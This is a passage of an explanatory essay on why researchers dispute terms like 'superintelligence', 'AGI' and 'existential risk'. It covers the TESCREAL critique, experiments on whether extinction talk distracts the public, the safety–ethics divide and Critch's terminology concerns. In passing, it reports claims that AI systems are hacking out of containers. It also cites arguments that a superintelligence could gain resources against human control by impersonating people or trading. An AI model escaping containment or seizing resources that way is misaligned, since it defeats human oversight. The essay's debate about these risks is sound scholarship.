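Agreeing on a definition would remove differences like the one between Ana and Ben, but probably not the largest ones. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast and compare optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the risk negligible, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover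 from its failures.

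## Why do some researchers reject this vocabulary, and what do others reply?

Yampolskiy and LeCun can disagree about the odds of extinction because they mean much the same thing by the word. Other researchers think people shouldn't be arguing in these terms. They object that words such as "superintelligence", "AGI" and "existential risk" carry an ideology, distract from the people AI already harms, help the companies that build it, or describe nothing scientists could study.

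### The "TESCREAL" critique

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements and beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want our descendants to settle space and become minds very unlike ours. Singularitarians expect people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Longtermists hold that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

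Gebru and Torres introduce their 2024 paper by asking how AGI became "a dominant goal in AI" (*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded). They answer that the ideals behind this goal come from Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their history as two waves of eugenics, the first meant to control who had children and the second to improve people through technology. According to the 2024 paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, the old eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices survive among people who want to build AGI. Gebru and Torres also think that talk of "safety" helps those people avoid accountability.

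This criticism has some basis in history. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist. Bostrom's 2002 classes of existential disaster relied on the idea of "posthumanity", so anyone who used them was using a transhumanist idea of what the future is for.

Others usually reply that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin, and compares this to calling someone a eugenicist because their great-great-grandfather was one. Whether people could lose control of a machine depends on the machine and the people, not on who first worried about it. In 1951, long before anyone called themselves an effective altruist or a longtermist, Alan Turing expected machines to take control.

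Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, adds a charge of the fallacy of composition, treating what is true of some members of a group as true of the whole. Vilaça has a personal stake in the dispute because Torres cited a paper he co-wrote when objecting to "digital eugenics". He says the paper considered only what to do if extinction were imminent and irreversible, and argued that leaving silicon successors with some human value would be better than doing nothing. He also objects that calling a view eugenics makes it sound reprehensible before anyone has examined the argument for it.

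Brennan is more sympathetic to the acronym, because a name for shared assumptions is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Both nonetheless assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon get very strange. A medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on. But many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, so Brennan doesn't consider the seven beliefs one ideology. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, and needs no theory about the far future to do so.

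These replies work well for "extinction risk", since extinction is the same event whoever describes it, but less well for "existential risk". A definition based on humanity's "potential" requires a view about which futures are good, and critics can fairly ask whose view that is.

Apart from their historical argument, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" for safety, because nobody can list everything it might do. They therefore want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, such as translation, which engineers can test by checking whether the system does its job. Evaluators partly avoid this problem by testing models for particular dangers, such as giving help with biological weapons, which doesn't require a definition of AGI. But passing these tests shows only that a model probably lacks the dangers tested for.

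### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. A committee of Britain's House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The argument is that attention, money and parliamentary time are limited, so a minister who works on hypothetical machines has less time for present harms, such as a welfare program that wrongly accuses people of fraud.

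*Big bang, low bar* answers the editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to pay some attention to extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so has no downsides. That depends on how people behave.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, and preregistered their hypotheses. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the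 New York Times. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. "Not significant" means the change could easily be due to chance after the researchers corrected for the number of things they tested.

| Statement rated | Earlier experiment | Final experiment (4,800 people) |
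|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for immediate harm should be negative. Only one is negative, and the larger experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

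This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses, but it is little evidence about policymakers or funders. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to give less to one if it gives more to the other. Five headlines are also a weak substitute for years of lobbying. To test the claim about funders, researchers would need grant records showing whether foundations that began funding work on extinction cut their spending on present harms or used money that would have gone to something else.

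Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, looked at policymakers and companies less formally. They think ChatGPT explains the growth in AI investment better than talk of extinction does. They also point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 while vetoing one on catastrophic risk, though the state passed a catastrophic-risk law, SB 53, a year later. They concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about current harms might want developers to remove biased material from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective.

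President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows how hard it is to tell whether talk of existential risk distracts policymakers from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues count the order as evidence against distraction because it addressed bias, fraud and lost jobs. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, counts it as evidence for distraction. His *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) notes that the order's strongest duties fell on developers of very large models. Both descriptions are accurate, because the order covered several present harms but imposed its strongest obligations to address future ones.

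Britain's renamed AI Security Institute, which does not focus on bias, is probably the clearest case of an institution turning away from a present harm. But its priorities include fraud and child sexual abuse material, which are also present harms, and a government can lose interest in bias for political reasons unrelated to concern about extinction.

### Whom the words serve

O'Sullivan's main objection is that talk of superintelligence is "a sophisticated apparatus of power." He notes that the people who warn about these systems most loudly are building them. He argues that warning of catastrophe makes executives look indispensable, that the race to build AGI first lets them justify almost any use of resources, and that claiming to be uniquely responsible helps them avoid democratic oversight.

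He thinks the vocabulary contributes to this by making the technology seem inevitable. "Artificial general intelligence" replaced "artificial intelligence" in public discussion as though it were the natural next stage, and "superintelligence" then looked like the stage after that. "Alignment" implies that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. "Compute", the industry's word for computing power, makes it sound like oil, something for governments to stockpile. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly traces the revival of "AGI" to companies such as OpenAI, which first used it as shorthand for a machine to rival human intelligence and later made it central to their marketing.

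Campaigners against superintelligence use the word without treating superintelligence as inevitable. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing it, which would make no sense if the word implied that it was coming regardless. Similarly, people can talk about "nuclear winter" without believing that one will happen. O'Sullivan himself proposes that developers should have to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements should limit the most dangerous research, and many of those campaigners would agree.

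This reply answers the objection about inevitability better than the one about attention. A campaign for a ban still draws attention to a future machine rather than, in O'Sullivan's example, to the Amazon warehouse worker whose every movement an algorithm directs.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that AI executives warn of extinction to avoid regulation, since tobacco and energy executives have usually played down the dangers of their products. O'Sullivan could answer that AI executives present themselves as the only people responsible enough to be trusted with the technology. He cites OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and lost the struggle that followed once Microsoft and most of the staff backed him. That episode is evidence that commercial interests prevailed at one company, but not that the warnings were false. Some of the people giving them have no company to promote. Geoffrey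 Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

Rejecting the vocabulary also has a political disadvantage. In February, Kagan-Kans (2026) argued in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left had chosen to hate, mock and ignore AI, and had ceded the debate to the right. Seven months later, Bernie Sanders was sponsoring a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

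Some of the AI industry's opponents accept part of the vocabulary and reject the rest. In *Big AI to humanity*, Matthew Butterick (2026), a lawyer in eight copyright cases against AI companies, criticizes imagining AI catastrophe as science fiction, which he calls the "Skynet fallacy" after the machine in the *Terminator* films. He thinks such scenarios mostly express fear and don't help find realistic policies. But in 2024 he predicted that a failure of "alignment" was much more likely to cause a catastrophe than a malicious machine, and he accepts that AI systems are already hacking their way out of containers.

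### Intelligence, power and the goal of AGI

A critic can reject "superintelligence" as a poor concept without questioning anyone's motives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did so in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which they offered as an alternative to seeing AI as a potential superintelligence. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without resembling a separate species. In their view, the important property is power, the ability to change one's environment, and intelligence is only one source of it. People today can cross oceans in hours and cure infections that killed their ancestors because they have better tools and institutions, not better brains.

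The word "superintelligence" makes it easy to move from a claim about thinking to a claim about power, as Swoboda and colleagues do when they discuss whether people could stop a dangerous machine. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and others had argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips, so it would have a reason to keep us alive until machines ran the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could probably get resources without our help, for instance by making money on financial markets or impersonating people online.

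Bostrom's definition guarantees superior planning, but not that superior planning is enough, since even the best trader in the world can't buy chips that no factory has made. Defenders can answer that a few people have gained control of whole countries largely through persuasion and strategy, and that a machine would be better at both. That may well be right, but the argument rests on history rather than on the definition.

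Critics also disagree with Bostrom about what intelligence includes. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has said she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to values such as not killing people. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a machine could understand those values perfectly and still not share them. Mitchell may be using Bostrom's concept of intelligence and predicting that such a machine would care about these values, or she may be using a broader concept, under which a machine without a conscience wouldn't count as superintelligent.

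*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blogger's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This suggestion has the same weakness as the argument from eugenics, because it explains why people hold a belief without showing that the belief is wrong.

The objection to "AGI" concerns its use as a goal. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term has caused controversy instead of helping researchers agree on what to pursue. Researchers who say they are working towards AGI appear to share an aim when they don't. The goal may also have become dominant because of money and circumstance rather than merit, and the word "general" lets developers put off deciding what a system is for and who should benefit. The paper recommends multiple specific goals. Engineers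 can measure progress towards a specific goal, such as more accurate diagnoses in a hospital, but not progress towards AGI.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that even "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies. She says it was a marketing term from the start and helped the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop combine several unrelated problems into one grant proposal. People now use it for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate and match photographs of faces. She argues that the shared name suggests a single technology that can do all of this.

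Results from 2026 count against parts of this critique. Companies that had been aiming at AGI for years built the systems that settled famous open problems in mathematics, so the badly defined goal evidently didn't prevent progress. Bender's point remains true of the category as a whole, especially now that the US government applies "Super Intelligence" to spam filters, but a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, and mathematics now looks like one of them. They also predicted that trained people would keep up with AI at forecasting elections and at persuading others to act against their own interests, and the results in mathematics don't settle either question.

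The same results support the complaint about definitions. Systems have become more capable, but people still disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI. Aguilera Briones describes the same pattern in 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. People largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. He adds that whoever sets the definition also decides when a company can say "we have arrived", which affects share prices and regulation. But he notes that research on systems' behavior and risks can continue without the label.

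Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, have since restated the case without assuming that AI is weak. They call advanced AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they reject the view that superintelligence would remove every practical obstacle, because they expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, a model might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need to test it on patients. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

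That position is better than doubting what AI can do, because new results in mathematics don't refute it. It is still vulnerable, because many of the obstacles exist only as long as people insist on them, and the classic worry about superintelligence is that people might lose the power to do so.

### One word, two communities

Gebru and the people she criticises mostly write for different colleagues. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45 percent of the selected papers used only safety keywords, 46 percent used only ethics keywords, and fewer than 10 percent used both.

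They found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. If authors from two groups of about this size chose partners at random, the figure would be around half. Only 17 percent of author pairs from different communities were connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the community labels.

The split is sharper between papers than between people, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used both sets of keywords. The 83 percent fits the separate figures for safety (73.5) and ethics (68.2) exactly if the calculation excludes these mixed authors or assigns them to one camp, and either choice would make the field look more divided than it is. Roytburg and Miller also stress that 58 percent of the shortest paths between the communities run through the top 1 percent of authors. But the figure was still 53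 percent with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few well-connected people has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

Roytburg and Miller say that safety researchers treat "alignment" as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. If a company's hiring program ranks applicants exactly as the company wants, a safety researcher might call it aligned, while an ethics researcher would ask why the company's wishes should count and the applicants' shouldn't. The two groups also use different words for similar work. "Interpretability" in safety and "transparency" in ethics both concern understanding how a system reaches its answers.

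Roytburg and Miller report complaints from both sides. Ethics researchers say that the focus on extinction postpones justice until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. Engineers reply that they often can't tell from a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly.

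### Complaints from within the field

People who worry about extinction have criticised the vocabulary too. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a 2020 blog post, discusses remarks by Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the paper that introduced "prepotent" AI. Critch said that around 2015 people began using "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing extinction, because it was hard to talk about bad outcomes. By 2020 this had led colleagues to tell him that navigation for self-driving cars was "not really AI safety". He thought safety normally means preventing sudden accidents, whereas AI might destroy humanity over several years, through many systems and people getting in each other's way. Preventing that seemed to him more like ethics.

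Critch also thought "alignment" was too narrow, and compared the problem to pollution. Each driver gains from driving, but everyone breathes the dirty air, which nobody wants. A million AI systems could likewise each do what their users want and together still ruin the world. He and David Krueger preferred "delegation" because it makes sense to ask how several humans delegate to several machines, but it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be aligned with people who want different things. His concern is close to the ethics researchers' question about whose interests count, though he reached it by thinking about extinction.

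Others in the field reply that researchers have to learn to align one machine with one person before they can handle many of each. Critch answered that companies will start selling powerful systems as soon as they can do that, which leaves little time for the harder problem.

The blogger admitted never having questioned the assumption that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe, and doubted that the question could have come up without a separate term for "existential safety". Critch also suggested "societal-scale risk" for disasters short of extinction. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement brought that term to a very large audience, but used it with a different meaning. It compares extinction from AI with "other societal-scale risks", which makes extinction one of those risks.
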